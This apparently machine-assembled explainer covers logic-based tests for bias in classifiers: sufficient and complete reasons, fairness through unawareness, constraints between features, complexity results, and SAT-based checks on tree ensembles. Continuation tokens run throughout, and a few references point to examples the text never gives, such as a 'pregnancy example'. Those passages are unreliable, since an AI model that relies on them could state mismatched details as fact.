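| Bob | {G}, {M, R} | {M, R} |
| Robin | {E, G}, {E, W}, {E, R}, {F, R}, {G, W} | none |
| April | {E}, {F}, {G, W} | none |

This form of the test also identifies the smallest changes to protected features that reverse the decision. Changing the hometown is enough for Scott, but for Bob both sex and hometown must change.

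It is especially easy to apply to a classifier written as brackets joined by "and". The admissions formula, for example, has five brackets:

(E or G) and (E or R) and (E or W) and (F or R) and (not F or G or W)

The complete reason for admitting an applicant is what remains after deleting everything that isn't true of that applicant. The admission is biased if one of the remaining brackets contains only R. This happens in the second bracket when the applicant failed the exam, and in the fourth when the applicant has applied before. The other three brackets don't contain R, so an admission by this classifier is biased exactly when the applicant failed the exam or has applied before.

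Rejections work the same way, starting from the negation of the formula, which Darwiche and Marquis also write as brackets:

(not E or F or not R) and (not E or not F or not G) and (not E or not F or not W) and (not G or not R or not W)

The first bracket shrinks to "not R" for repeat applicants who passed the exam, and the last bracket does so for applicants with both good grades and work experience. A rejection is biased if the applicant fits either description, and unbiased otherwise.

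### Testing a decision in one pass

Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm tests a decision for bias without listing reasons of either kind. It sets every unprotected characteristic in the complete reason to 1 and checks whether the result is always true. If so, the decision is unbiased.

This works because the complete reason can be treated as a list of sufficient reasons joined by "or". Setting the unprotected characteristics to 1 removes them from each reason. A reason without protected features is then always true, which makes the whole list true. If every reason contains a protected feature, each still depends on at least one protected characteristic, so the list is false when those characteristics are all false.

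Scott's complete reason is

R and (E or G) and (E or W) and (not F or G or W)

With E, "not F", G and W set to 1, each of the three longer brackets becomes 1 and only R remains. R is not always true, so the decision is biased.

Robin's complete reason is

[E and (F or R) and (G or W)] or (G and R and W)

With E, F, G and W set to 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1 whatever R is. The formula is then always true, so the decision is unbiased. The list of Robin's reasons confirms this, since EFG and EFW don't contain the hometown.

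To run the final check on a reason circuit, an auditor sets the protected features to 0 and computes the output in a single pass. The running time is proportional to the size of the circuit, however many protected features there are. By contrast, trying every combination of values for ten yes-or-no protected features would take 1,023 further runs of the classifier for each person.

An even simpler method, which doesn't use the complete reason, works for a decision diagram in which no path tests a feature twice. It follows the instance's own branch at every unprotected test and all the branches at every protected test. The decision is biased exactly when these paths lead to different decisions. In the admissions diagram, Scott and Robin both pass from the exam to first-time status. Scott then reaches the hometown test, where one branch leads to admission and the other to rejection. Robin goes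 on to grades and is admitted without a hometown test.

So an auditor with such a diagram doesn't need the complete reason to tell whether a single decision is biased. The complete reason still helps explain the bias, and it can provide evidence about decisions on other people.

If Scott were not from a rich hometown, the classifier would reject him because he would be neither a first-time applicant nor from a rich hometown. This rejection is also biased, since its only sufficient reason contains the hometown. A decision is biased whenever changing protected features can reverse it, even if another change, such as Scott becoming a first-time applicant, would reverse it too.

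### From one decision to the whole classifier

Three of Robin's five sufficient reasons, EGR, ERW and GRW, contain the hometown. The decision on Robin is unbiased, but any one of these reasons proves that the classifier makes a biased decision about someone else. Darwiche and Hirth's theorem is that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

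One direction is immediate because a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision. That decision has at least one sufficient reason, and all its sufficient reasons contain protected features.

EGR illustrates the other direction. It is a minimal guarantee of admission, so E and G don't guarantee admission without R, and the classifier must reject at least one applicant who has both E and G. An otherwise identical applicant from a rich hometown has E, G and R, so the classifier admits them. These two applicants differ only in hometown but get different decisions, so both decisions are biased.

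The same argument works for any sufficient reason that contains protected features. If there are several, one removes them all, finds an instance that matches the rest of the reason but gets a different decision, and then restores them all.

The proof also helps to locate the biased decisions. Among applicants who passed the exam (E) and have good grades (G), the classifier rejects only those who have applied before and don't come from a rich hometown. EGR therefore points to biased decisions about repeat applicants. GRW also points to biased decisions about applicants who failed the exam, because good grades and work experience are enough for them only if they come from a rich hometown.

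April differs from Robin only in hometown, and her admission is also unbiased. But her two reasons, EFG and EFW, don't include the hometown, so they can't show that the classifier is biased. In this classifier, a rich hometown can help an applicant but never hurt one, so "not R" can't be part of a reason for admission.

The reasons for a decision may prove that a classifier is biased without containing every protected feature it uses. Suppose Lisa, who has good grades (G), passed the exam (E) and comes from a rich hometown (R), applies to the classifier that admitted Bob. Her sufficient reasons are GE and GR. The decision is unbiased because GE contains no protected feature, but the classifier is biased because GR contains her hometown, which is protected. Neither reason contains her sex, although the classifier also uses that feature, since it would admit Nancy if she were a man.

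Darwiche and Hirth give the example of Nancy and Heather, two applicants who get different decisions because of their hometowns. Both are women with good grades who failed the exam, but Heather is admitted because she comes from a rich hometown. Bob differs from Heather only in sex, and he is admitted too. Changing Bob's sex and then his hometown gives Nancy's application, and the decision changes only when the hometown does.

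Any two instances that differ only in protected features are connected by a chain of this kind. If they get different decisions, the decision must change at some step, and that step changes just one feature. A biased classifier therefore always has two instances that differ in a single protected feature and get different decisions. Changing one protected feature at a time on every instance will detect any biased classifier, although it can miss a biased decision such as Bob's.

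Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature useful if changing it alone changes the decision on at least one instance. In their terms, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its protected features is useful, provided that every combination of feature values is possible.

### When a protected feature appears in the circuit

A reason circuit may contain a protected feature that is in none of the sufficient reasons, so merely finding one there doesn't prove that the classifier is biased. The bracket form of April's complete reason, for example, has two redundant brackets with "not R". The correct check, which Darwiche and Hirth also provide, is to set the protected feature to true in the complete reason, then to false, and compare the two results. If they are not equivalent, the feature is in at least one sufficient reason, and the classifier is biased. Robin's complete reason gives

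- with R true: [E and (G or W)] or (G and W)
- with R false: E and F and (G or W)

A repeat applicant who passed the exam and has good grades satisfies the first formula but not the second, so the classifier is biased. April's complete reason reduces to "E and F and (G or W)" in both cases, so the check doesn't establish whether the classifier is biased.

Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper gives a linear running time for testing whether a decision is biased, but none for this comparison, which is difficult because two circuits can look quite different and still be equivalent. Researchers also study the question as the "feature membership problem". *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* describes this as the problem of deciding whether a given feature, possibly a sensitive one, is in some explanation of a decision.

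Capdevielle and Cifuentes report how hard this problem is for several kinds of classifier. For decision trees, an algorithm solves it in time at most proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size. The algorithm writes the complete reason as brackets, one for each path to a different decision, and removes every bracket that contains another. Any feature that remains is in at least one sufficient reason. For April, this removes the two brackets with "not R" and leaves only E, F, G and W.

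Any remaining feature must be in a sufficient reason. Suppose x is a characteristic in one of the remaining brackets, and we rule out the others in its bracket. Every other bracket still has at least one characteristic available, because otherwise it would lie entirely inside x's bracket, and the algorithm would have removed x's bracket. We can therefore choose an available characteristic from every bracket. Removing unnecessary characteristics from this selection gives a sufficient reason, which must contain x because x is the only one chosen from its bracket.

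The method doesn't carry over to decision diagrams, which can have exponentially many paths. If paths may test the features in different orders, the problem is NP-complete. For OBDDs, in which all paths use the same order, its complexity was still open when Capdevielle and Cifuentes wrote their paper.

It can therefore be harder to determine whether the reasons for one decision contain a protected feature than whether the classifier depends on that feature at all. For an OBDD, one can check the latter in polynomial time by fixing the feature to each of its values and testing whether the resulting diagrams are equivalent. Inferring this dependence from a decision's reasons is mainly useful to someone who has the complete reason but no access to the classifier, such as an applicant who has received an explanation.

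### All 32 decisions

The admissions classifier is small enough to check every decision. Besides the six prime implicants for admission, this requires the six for rejection:

- not E, not G
- not E, not W
- not E, not R
- not F, not R
- F, not G, not W
- not G, not W, not R

The four unprotected features have 16 combinations of values, each of which occurs with and without a rich hometown:

| Unprotected characteristics | Combinations | Decision with a rich hometown | Decision without one |
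|---|---|---|---|
| E, F, and at least one of G and W | 3 | admitted, unbiased, hometown in some reasons | admitted, unbiased, hometown in no reason |
| E, not F | 4 | admitted, biased | rejected, biased |
| not E, G, W | 2 | admitted, biased | rejected, biased |
| E, F, not G, not W | 1 | rejected, unbiased, hometown in no reason | rejected, unbiased, hometown in some reasons |
| not E, and at most one of G and W | 6 | rejected, unbiased, hometown in no reason | rejected, unbiased, hometown in some reasons |

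For six of the combinations, the decision depends on the hometown, which makes 12 biased decisions. Each of the other ten combinations leads to two unbiased decisions. One has the hometown in some of its reasons, which still proves that the classifier is biased, and the other has it in none, which shows nothing about bias.

The last ten decisions are the three admissions of applicants without a rich hometown and the seven rejections of applicants with one. These applicants got their decisions despite their hometown, so it can't be among the reasons. To find out whether the classifier favors people from rich hometowns, an auditor should therefore examine the admission of someone from a rich hometown or the rejection of someone who isn't from one. For this classifier, any of those 22 decisions would prove the bias.

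One complete reason can thus prove that a classifier is biased, but not that it is unbiased. An auditor who saw only April's complete reason would have no evidence of bias, whether or not the classifier used hometowns. To prove that there is no bias, an auditor has to rule out protected features in the reasons for every admission. This also covers the rejections, because if a formula doesn't depend on a feature, neither does its negation.

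Darwiche and Marquis describe all the biased admissions with a single formula. They first find the applicants who get in whatever their hometown, by deleting R from every bracket of the admissions formula. The result simplifies to

E and F and (G or W)

An admission is biased if the applicant doesn't satisfy this formula. Six admitted applicants don't, and all six are from rich hometowns. We can also use their description to check, for example, whether any of them failed the exam. Adding "not E" to it gives "not E and G and R and W", so some failed, and all who failed have good grades and work experience.

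The number of biased decisions matters because a classifier counts as biased whether it makes few or many of them. Darwiche and Hirth describe another classifier that admits applicants who passed the exam and have at least one of good grades, work experience, a previous application or a rich hometown. The hometown makes a difference only to first-time applicants who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience. Only two of the 32 decisions are biased, but this classifier counts as biased just as the one with 12 biased decisions does.

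Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose scoring each feature by the number of instances for which changing it can change the decision. In the main admissions classifier, the score is 16 for the exam, 12 for the hometown, and 8 each for first-time status, grades and work experience. On this measure, the hometown, which is the protected feature, has more influence than every other feature except the exam.

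Such counts give every possible applicant the same weight, so they don't measure how often bias occurs in practice. All 12 biased decisions concern people who failed the exam or have applied before. If all the actual applicants were first-time applicants who had passed the exam, none of the decisions about them would be biased, even though the classifier would still be biased.

### Fairness through unawareness

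A classifier makes no biased decisions exactly when it satisfies what fairness research already called fairness through unawareness, meaning that any two instances with the same unprotected features get the same decision. If two such instances get different decisions, they differ only in protected features, so both decisions are biased. Conversely, if a decision is biased, some instance that differs only in protected features gets a different decision, so the classifier doesn't satisfy fairness through unawareness.

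Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, compare this condition with two others that concern reasons:

- Existential fairness: every decision has at least one sufficient reason without protected features.
- Universal fairness: no sufficient reason for any decision contains a protected feature.

They prove that all three are equivalent if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones. This may seem surprising, because universal fairness is more demanding than existential fairness for a single decision. For example, the decision on Robin has two reasons without the hometown and three with it, so it meets the existential condition but not the universal one.

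For a whole classifier, the difference disappears. If any reason for any decision contains a protected feature, then by Darwiche and Hirth's theorem the classifier makes at least one biased decision. Every reason for that biased decision contains a protected feature, so the classifier violates existential fairness as well.

Cooper and Bousdira also prove that testing a classifier for fairness through unawareness is coNP-complete. Confirming a violation is easy once it has been found, because it only requires running the classifier on two instances. But no known method can always quickly establish that there are no violations. The classifier "X or φ", where X is protected and φ is a formula without X, shows why. If φ is always true, everyone gets a yes and the classifier is unbiased. If φ is false for some combination of the other features, X decides the outcome for that combination. Testing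 this classifier for bias therefore means checking whether φ is always true, which is coNP-complete for arbitrary formulas.

A classifier satisfies fairness through unawareness if its decisions don't depend on the protected feature, even if its formula contains that feature. For example, if R is the protected feature, the formula "(R and G) or (not R and G)" satisfies this criterion because it is equivalent to G. A classifier that never receives the protected feature as an input also satisfies the criterion, even if its other inputs carry much the same information.

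Unawareness alone also doesn't determine how to correct a biased classifier. The college could treat all applicants as if they came from a rich hometown, which would admit 18 of the 32 possible applicants instead of 12, or as if they didn't, which would admit only six. More generally, it could keep all 20 unbiased decisions and choose a single decision for each of the six combinations of the other features where the hometown now matters. This gives 2^6 = 64 classifiers, all of which satisfy fairness through unawareness.

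## What if the features constrain one another?

Darwiche and Hirth's test for bias compares a person with others who differ only in protected features, and it assumes that such people could exist. A constraint is a rule that makes some combinations of feature values impossible, so it can rule these people out. Cooper and Bousdira describe two ways the comparison then fails.

In their first example, an employer's classifier awards bonuses by this formula:

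(male and goals met) or (female and goals met)

Every employee in the data is either male or female and not both, and both features are protected. If a man met his goals, changing only "male" to no produces an employee who is neither male nor female, and who gets no bonus under the formula. The test therefore reports bias, but wrongly, because among possible employees the classifier gives a bonus to exactly those who met their goals. Such formulas arise easily in machine learning, where engineers often split a feature with several categories into one yes-or-no feature per category.

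In the second failure, the test instead misses bias that exists. Suppose the law lets only women take three months of parental leave, and a classifier gives a bonus to men and refuses it to women. Sex is a protected feature, but leave is not. To show that the classifier was biased against a woman who took leave, the test would have to find a man who took leave and got the bonus, but no such man can exist. The test therefore finds no bias, although the classifier refused her because she is a woman.

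Running the formula on the impossible case of a man on leave doesn't help, because the result is arbitrary. The formulas "not female" and "not female and no leave" give the same decision for every possible employee, but for a man on leave the first gives a yes and the second a no. Whether the woman's refusal counts as biased would then depend on which formula was used.

### Sufficient reasons under constraints

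*Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2022) treats a classifier as undefined on impossible instances. A sufficient reason must still be minimal, but it only has to guarantee the decision for every possible instance that has its characteristics.

The admissions classifier shows the effect. Suppose that until this year the college accepted applications only from rich hometowns. Every repeat applicant then comes from one, so "not F, not R" is impossible, which leaves 24 of the 32 applicants. Scott's sufficient reasons change as follows:

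| Ignoring the constraint | Taking it into account |
|---|---|
| EGR | EG |
| ERW | EW |
| E(not F)R | E(not F) |
| GRW | GRW |
| | (not F)GW |

EG is now enough because first-time applicants who pass the exam and have good grades always get in. Repeat applicants all come from a rich hometown, so those who pass the exam get in too.

Gorji and Rubin (2021) prove in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* that every sufficient reason found without the constraints contains one that takes them into account. A set of characteristics that guarantees the decision for all instances also guarantees it for those the constraints allow, though the set may no longer be minimal. The shortest reason therefore never gets longer. The number of reasons can still grow, as it does for Scott. They give the example of a tic-tac-toe position that a decision tree classifies as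 a win. The decision has 8 reasons without constraints, 11 if no square can hold both marks, and 46 if the players must also take turns.

No new algorithm is necessary. If C is the constraint and φ the classifier's formula, the sufficient reasons for a positive decision are those of the ordinary formula

(not C) or φ

For a negative decision, φ is replaced by its negation. All the methods for computing complete reasons apply to this formula, and for Scott they give

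(E or G) and (E or W) and (E or not F or R) and (not F or G or W)

Using "C and φ" instead would count impossible instances as rejections. This may seem more natural, but it makes the reasons for positive decisions longer, because each one must also guarantee that the constraint holds.

Gorji and Rubin measured the gain on a decision tree that predicts recovery from head injuries, based on the records of 6,945 patients. The constraints came from splitting features such as age band into yes-or-no features. They compared results for the 5,440 instances that had no reason with only one or two characteristics. Without the constraints, the shortest reason had three characteristics for 27 percent of these instances and five for 44 percent. With the constraints, it had three for 56 percent and five for 7 percent.

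Constraints can instead make necessary reasons larger. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) proves that every necessary reason computed with the constraints contains one computed without them. For example, Scott's necessary reason {R} grows to {E, not F, R}. If only his rich hometown changed, he would be an impossible applicant. If he also became a first-time applicant, he would have April's characteristics and still get in, so he must also fail the exam to be rejected.

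Yu and colleagues also measured both effects. For a list of if-then rules learned from the Adult census data, constraints cut the average size of the smallest sufficient reason from 7.46 features to 3.65 and raised that of the smallest necessary reason from 1.00 to 1.60. On the COMPAS data, the first average fell from 5.65 to 3.74 and the second rose from 1.01 to 1.15.

### Coverage

Gorji and Rubin's definition removes the false alarm about bonuses, since the only sufficient reason for a bonus is now "goals met". It doesn't solve the problem of the woman on leave. The refusal has two sufficient reasons, "female" and "took leave". The second contains no protected feature, so the decision would still pass as unbiased, even though "took leave" guarantees a refusal only because everyone who took leave is a woman.

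Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, remove such reasons by comparing the cases each one covers. The coverage of a set of characteristics is the set of possible instances that have all of them. One reason subsumes another if its coverage includes all of the other's, and strictly subsumes it if its coverage is also larger. "Female" strictly subsumes "took leave" because it covers all women, while "took leave" covers only the women who took leave.

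We call a sufficient reason a broadest reason if no other sufficient reason strictly subsumes it. (Cooper and Bousdira call this a PI-explanation, a name that other researchers use for any sufficient reason.) Without constraints, one set of characteristics subsumes another only if the other set contains it, so every sufficient reason is a broadest reason. With the constraint on repeat applicants, one of Scott's five reasons, (not F)GW, is no longer a broadest reason. Everyone it covers comes from a rich hometown, so GRW covers them too, along with some first-time applicants.

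This condition can greatly reduce the number of reasons. In an example based on Cooper and Amgoud's, a classifier returns the value of one feature, which is true exactly when at least ten of twenty other features are true. If all 21 features are true, any ten of the twenty form a sufficient reason, so there are 184,756 reasons besides the feature itself. The feature strictly subsumes them all, so it is the only broadest reason.

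Gorji and Rubin considered a condition of this kind in their 2021 version but decided against it because it can eliminate shorter reasons. For example, one reason for a head-injury patient's predicted recovery has three characteristics, including the patient's age band, the first of seven. Another has four, and replaces the age band with the condition that the patient is in neither of the two oldest bands. This longer reason covers more patients. Reporting both, as Gorji and Rubin do, is reasonable for a reader who wants a brief explanation. Coverage matters more for detecting bias, since a narrow reason may hold only because of a protected feature that it doesn't mention.

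### Fair and unfair decisions

Cooper and Bousdira call an explanation fair if it is a broadest reason without protected features. They use this to classify decisions:

- A decision is existentially fair if at least one of its broadest reasons is fair.
- It is universally fair if all of them are.
- It is unfair if none of them is.

Without constraints, a decision is unfair exactly when it is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. With constraints, these definitions give the right answer in both opening examples. Every bonus decision in the first is universally fair, and the refusal of the woman on leave in the second is unfair because its only broadest reason is "female".

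Scott's admission was biased without the constraint on repeat applicants, but with it the admission is existentially fair, since EG, EW and E(not F) don't contain the hometown. This seems right, because every possible applicant with an exam pass and good grades gets in, wherever they come from. The classifier still makes unfair decisions about other people. A first-time applicant who failed the exam but has good grades and work experience gets in only if they come from a rich hometown.

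Ignoring a constraint can also hide bias, as in Cooper and Bousdira's example of an adoption agency. The agency decides whether a couple may adopt a child, using three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent, whether the child is of the same race as the second parent, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. Only the third is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The example takes it to be legitimate to prefer parents of the child's race. The agency approves a couple in two cases:

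- The child is of the same race as both parents.
- The child is of a different race from both parents, and the parents are of the same race as each other.

If two of the three features are true, the third must be true as well, because all three people are then of the same race. This leaves five possible families:

| Child and first parent | Child and second parent | The two parents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
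| same | same | same | approve |
| same | different | different | refuse |
| different | same | different | refuse |
| different | different | same | approve |
| different | different | different | refuse |

The last two columns match exactly, so the agency approves a couple if and only if the parents are of the same race.

Without the constraint, the only sufficient reason for approving the family in the first row is that the child is of the same race as each parent. This reason doesn't contain the protected feature, so the decision looks universally fair. With the constraint, "the parents are of the same race" is also a sufficient reason. It covers two of the five families, while the other reason covers only one, so it is the only broadest reason and the decision is unfair.

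The opposite error occurs with a classifier that offers free training to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. If maternity leave is protected and we ignore constraints, the only reason for an offer contains a protected feature, so the offer appears biased. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so "not employed" is a sufficient reason by itself, and the offer is fair.

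Both of these constraints link a protected feature to an unprotected one. Cooper and Bousdira prove that constraints among unprotected features alone never affect whether a decision has a fair explanation, so an auditor testing for existential fairness can ignore them. Constraints among protected features alone can matter, as with "male" and "female" in the bonus example. Ignoring them can make a fair decision look unfair, but can't make an unfair decision look existentially fair.

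### Three standards for a classifier

Under constraints, existential and universal fairness are defined using broadest reasons, and a classifier meets either standard only if all its decisions do. The third standard, constrained unawareness, applies fairness through unawareness only to instances the constraints allow.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, because every decision has at least one broadest reason. Existential fairness in turn implies constrained unawareness. If a decision has a fair explanation, everyone with the same unprotected features has all the characteristics in that explanation, and so gets the same decision.

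Constrained unawareness is the weakest of the three, and a classifier can satisfy it even if its output is simply the protected feature. Suppose the protected feature X is true if and only if exactly one of the unprotected features Y and Z is true, and the classifier outputs X. The values of Y and Z then determine X, so no two possible instances differ only in X, and the classifier satisfies constrained unawareness.

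We can see the dependence by comparing which instances each reason covers. For an instance with X, Y and not Z, the sufficient reasons are X alone and "Y, not Z". X also covers the instance with Z and not Y, so it strictly subsumes the other reason. The same is true of all four possible instances, so every decision is unfair.

In another, more realistic example from Cooper and Bousdira, a company lets employees work from home if they recently took parental leave before or after a birth, except for part-time employees who took both. Under company policy, women take both kinds of leave or neither, and part-time men can't take both. The rule for working from home doesn't mention sex, so it satisfies constrained unawareness. But no part-time woman can work from home, while a part-time man can if he took one kind of leave.

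Suppose a woman who works part-time and took both kinds of leave is refused. One sufficient reason for the refusal is that she works part-time and took both kinds of leave. Another is that she is a woman who works part-time. The second reason covers everyone the first does, as well as part-time women who took no leave, so it strictly subsumes the first, and the refusal is unfair.

To see why the three standards coincide if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, it remains only to prove that constrained unawareness then implies universal fairness:

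1. Take any broadest reason for the decision on an instance x, and let S be its unprotected part.
2. Let y be any possible instance that has the characteristics in S. Build a third instance, z, with y's unprotected features and x's protected ones.
3. Since no constraint links the two groups of features, z is possible.
4. z has every characteristic in the reason, so it gets the same decision as x.
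5. z has the same unprotected features as y, so by constrained unawareness it also gets the same decision as y.

So y gets the same decision as x, which means S alone guarantees the decision. A sufficient reason is minimal, so it contains nothing beyond S and therefore no protected features. In the example with X, Y and Z, the third step fails because combining one instance's Y and Z with another's X can produce an impossible instance.

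### Loose constraints

Constraints between protected and unprotected features don't always make constrained unawareness differ from existential fairness. The two can differ when a person's unprotected features together imply a protected characteristic that other people also have. The protected characteristic then has wider coverage and can displace a fair reason. Cooper and Bousdira call constraints loose at an instance if none of its protected characteristics strictly subsumes all its unprotected characteristics taken together. They prove that a decision is existentially fair if the constraints are loose at the instance and every possible person with the same unprotected features gets the same decision.

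In the example of working from home, the constraints are loose for a full-time man who took no leave, because a woman could have the same unprotected features. They are not loose for the part-time woman who took both kinds of leave, because her hours and leave imply that she is a woman, and there are other women with different hours or leave. Before seeing any classifier, an auditor can check where the constraints are loose, and then has to search for fair explanations only where they are not.

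Looseness is sufficient for this purpose but not necessary. Scott's admission has fair explanations even though the constraint on repeat applicants isn't loose for him. It isn't loose because his earlier application implies a rich hometown, which many first-time applicants also have.

### The cost of checking

Testing a classifier for unawareness remains coNP-complete when there are constraints. If the constraints and the classifier can both be written as Boolean formulas, the test takes a single call to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The solver searches for two instances that satisfy the constraints and have the same unprotected features but different decisions.

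The other standards appear to be harder. Computer scientists rank such problems in the polynomial hierarchy by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. The first level contains NP, with questions of the form "is there an x such that ...?", and coNP, with questions of the form "is it true for all x that ...?". Each further level adds one alternation. Cooper and Bousdira prove these results:

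| Question | Level of the hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Does the classifier satisfy constrained unawareness? | first (coNP-complete) |
| Are the constraints loose? | at most second |
| Is a decision existentially fair? | at most third |
| Is a decision universally fair? | at most third |
| Is the classifier universally fair? | at most third |
| Is the classifier existentially fair? | at most fourth |

A decision is existentially fair if there is a fair reason such that, for all rival reasons with protected features, there is an instance showing that the rival fails to guarantee the decision or to strictly subsume the fair reason. Testing the whole classifier puts "for all instances" in front, which adds a fourth layer. Universal fairness already begins with "for all", so extending it to every instance adds no layer. Existential fairness therefore has the higher bound, even though it is the weaker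 requirement. Except in the first row, these are only upper bounds, and Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether the questions about individual decisions are as hard as the third level allows.

Part of the difficulty comes from coverage itself. Cooper and Amgoud prove that just checking whether a given set that guarantees the decision has the widest possible coverage is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They suggest comparing only the instances in a data set, which takes polynomial time, but the resulting reasons may not hold outside it. For example, in a data set without a platypus, "milks its young" could be a reason for classifying a mouse as a mammal and "lays eggs" a reason for classifying an eagle as something else, even though a platypus does both.

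Constraints can make even Gorji and Rubin's simpler reasons hard to find. Finding one sufficient reason for a decision tree is easy without constraints, but *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) proves that it is NP-hard under arbitrary constraints. The problem stays easy if one can quickly check what the constraints imply, as with numerical thresholds, where "income of at least 40,000" implies "income of at least 30,000".

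### A perfect copy of a protected feature

Existential fairness has a serious weakness, because a classifier can pass it while deciding by a protected feature alone. Suppose a protected feature X and an unprotected feature Y always have the same value, and the classifier outputs the value of X. Each decision then has two sufficient reasons, one with X and one with Y. They cover the same instances, so neither strictly subsumes the other. The reason with Y is fair, so the classifier passes.

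Adding a column to the data can even make an unfair classifier pass. In the example where X is true if exactly one of Y and Z is, every decision was unfair. If the data also contained an unprotected copy of X, every decision would have a fair explanation, though no decision would have changed.

Even in ordinary data, one feature can be an exact copy of another. Yu and colleagues extracted rules from a small sample of the Adult census records, two of which were that every married man is a husband and every married woman is a wife. Under these rules, the feature "relationship" exactly copies sex among married people. A classifier that approved husbands and refused wives would pass the test of existential fairness for this group.

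Universal fairness catches this case because the reason with the protected feature also counts. But it may rule out every useful classifier. If X and Y are the only features and always have the same value, there are only two possible instances. Any classifier that distinguishes them has X as a reason, so only a classifier that gives everyone the same decision is universally fair.

Cooper and Bousdira argue that the choice between existential and universal fairness depends on the application. Their second rule for the adoption agency approves a couple only if the child is of the same race as both parents. Every decision has a fair explanation, so the rule is existentially fair. But it excludes all mixed-race couples, and "the parents are of different races" is also a broadest reason for refusing them, so the rule is not universally fair. A third rule, which requires the child to be of the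 same race as at least one parent, is universally fair. Insisting on universal fairness is reasonable when such an alternative exists, but it could rule out every useful classifier when one feature is a perfect copy of a protected one.

In the hardest case, this answer still requires someone to judge whether the copy is a legitimate ground for decisions. One could protect the copy too, but Cooper and Bousdira warn against protecting every feature that a constraint links to a protected one. For example, being on maternity leave implies being employed, but that is no reason to protect employment.

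Universal fairness also depends on the copy being perfect. Suppose the classifier approves husbands and refuses wives, and just one woman could be recorded as a husband. "Male" then covers fewer people than "husband", and "female" no longer guarantees a refusal. The broadest reasons are now only "husband" and "wife", so the classifier is universally fair, although its decisions on everyone else have not changed. The rules that Yu and colleagues extracted averaged over 99 percent accuracy on new data, so at least some had exceptions. Cooper and Bousdira assume that the constraints are known and strict, and leave statistical correlations between features to later work.

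## Can the bias test be run on large models?

The classifiers in the examples so far can each be written in a line or two. A model in use may combine hundreds of trees or thousands of neurons, and it must be put into logical form before a logical test can begin. An auditor can compile the whole model into a circuit, or encode it and have a solver search for two instances that prove bias.

### Compiling the model

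Compiling a model can take a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once, and most questions about the model then take little computation to answer. Researchers first compiled naive Bayes classifiers, like the one in the pregnancy example. Darwiche and Hirth describe how researchers then extended the method to tree-structured Bayesian networks, later to Bayesian networks of any structure, and to some neural networks.

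This approach suits neural networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Such a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. The pregnancy classifier makes the same kind of calculation, so each neuron, too, computes a Boolean function of its inputs. Substituting these functions into one another, layer by layer, gives a formula for the whole network.

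Random forests are easier to translate because each tree is already a formula. With three trees A, B and C and a majority vote, the forest's formula is

(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

With hundreds of trees, a circuit that counts votes serves the same purpose. Converting the formula into a decision diagram or another form that allows fast answers is the hard part, because the result can be exponentially larger.

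Darwiche describes two neural networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 2 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used for training, but one compiled into a circuit with 3,653 edges and the other into one with 440. Each circuit gives its network's answer for all 2^256 possible images. So the number of inputs alone doesn't determine how hard a model is to compile. In 2020, Darwiche considered the compilers to be the bottleneck.

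### Searching for a pair

A solver can test a classifier for bias without compiling it. Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), write the query as

there are x, y₁ and y₂ such that φ(x, y₁) ≠ φ(x, y₂)

Here φ is the classifier, x is a set of values for the unprotected features, and y₁ and y₂ are two sets of values for the protected ones. In practice, the solver receives two copies of the classifier that share their unprotected inputs. If it finds a solution, the two instances prove that the classifier is biased, and if it proves that none exists, the classifier makes no biased decisions.

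For the admissions classifier, the two copies reduce to

- with a rich hometown: [E and (not F or G or W)] or (G and W)
- without one: E and F and (G or W)

The solver looks for values of E, F, G and W that make only one of these true. One solution is an applicant who failed the exam but has good grades and work experience.

If there are several protected features, the solver can check them one at a time, which makes each search smaller. This works because a biased classifier always has two instances that differ in just one protected feature and get different decisions.

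The test is coNP-complete for arbitrary formulas but easy for a single decision tree, where it compares each pair of paths that lead to different decisions. If the two paths have compatible conditions on the unprotected features, two instances that differ only in protected features can follow them and receive different decisions, which proves bias. An ensemble is harder to test because an instance follows a path in every tree at once. Fifty trees with eight endpoints each have 8^50 combinations of paths, or about 10^45, although many are contradictory.

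In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) study this problem for models that add up the outputs of many trees. They prove that finding a pair is NP-hard even if each tree contains only one test. With one test per tree, the model adds up one number per feature and compares the total with a threshold. If the protected feature contributes little, it can reverse a decision only when the other numbers add up to almost exactly the threshold. Choosing numbers that add up to a given total is a well-known NP-hard problem.

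These results describe the worst case. Modern solvers learn a rule from each failed attempt, and that rule may exclude a huge number of other combinations. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* that SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. A heavily biased model also has many solutions, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds.

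### The 2020 experiments

Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues tried the query on boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Their models had 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. They used the Adult and COMPAS data, German credit records, and the Ricci data, which come from a US Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters. For each data set, they trained ten models, each on a different 90 percent of the records, and used a laptop to test each protected feature separately.

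| Data set | Yes-or-no features | Tests | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 65 | 20 | 12.22 | 63.77 |
| COMPAS | 46 | 60 | 0.56 | 3.37 |
| German credit | 1,073 | 20 | 87.08 | 1,062.32 |
| Ricci | 235 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

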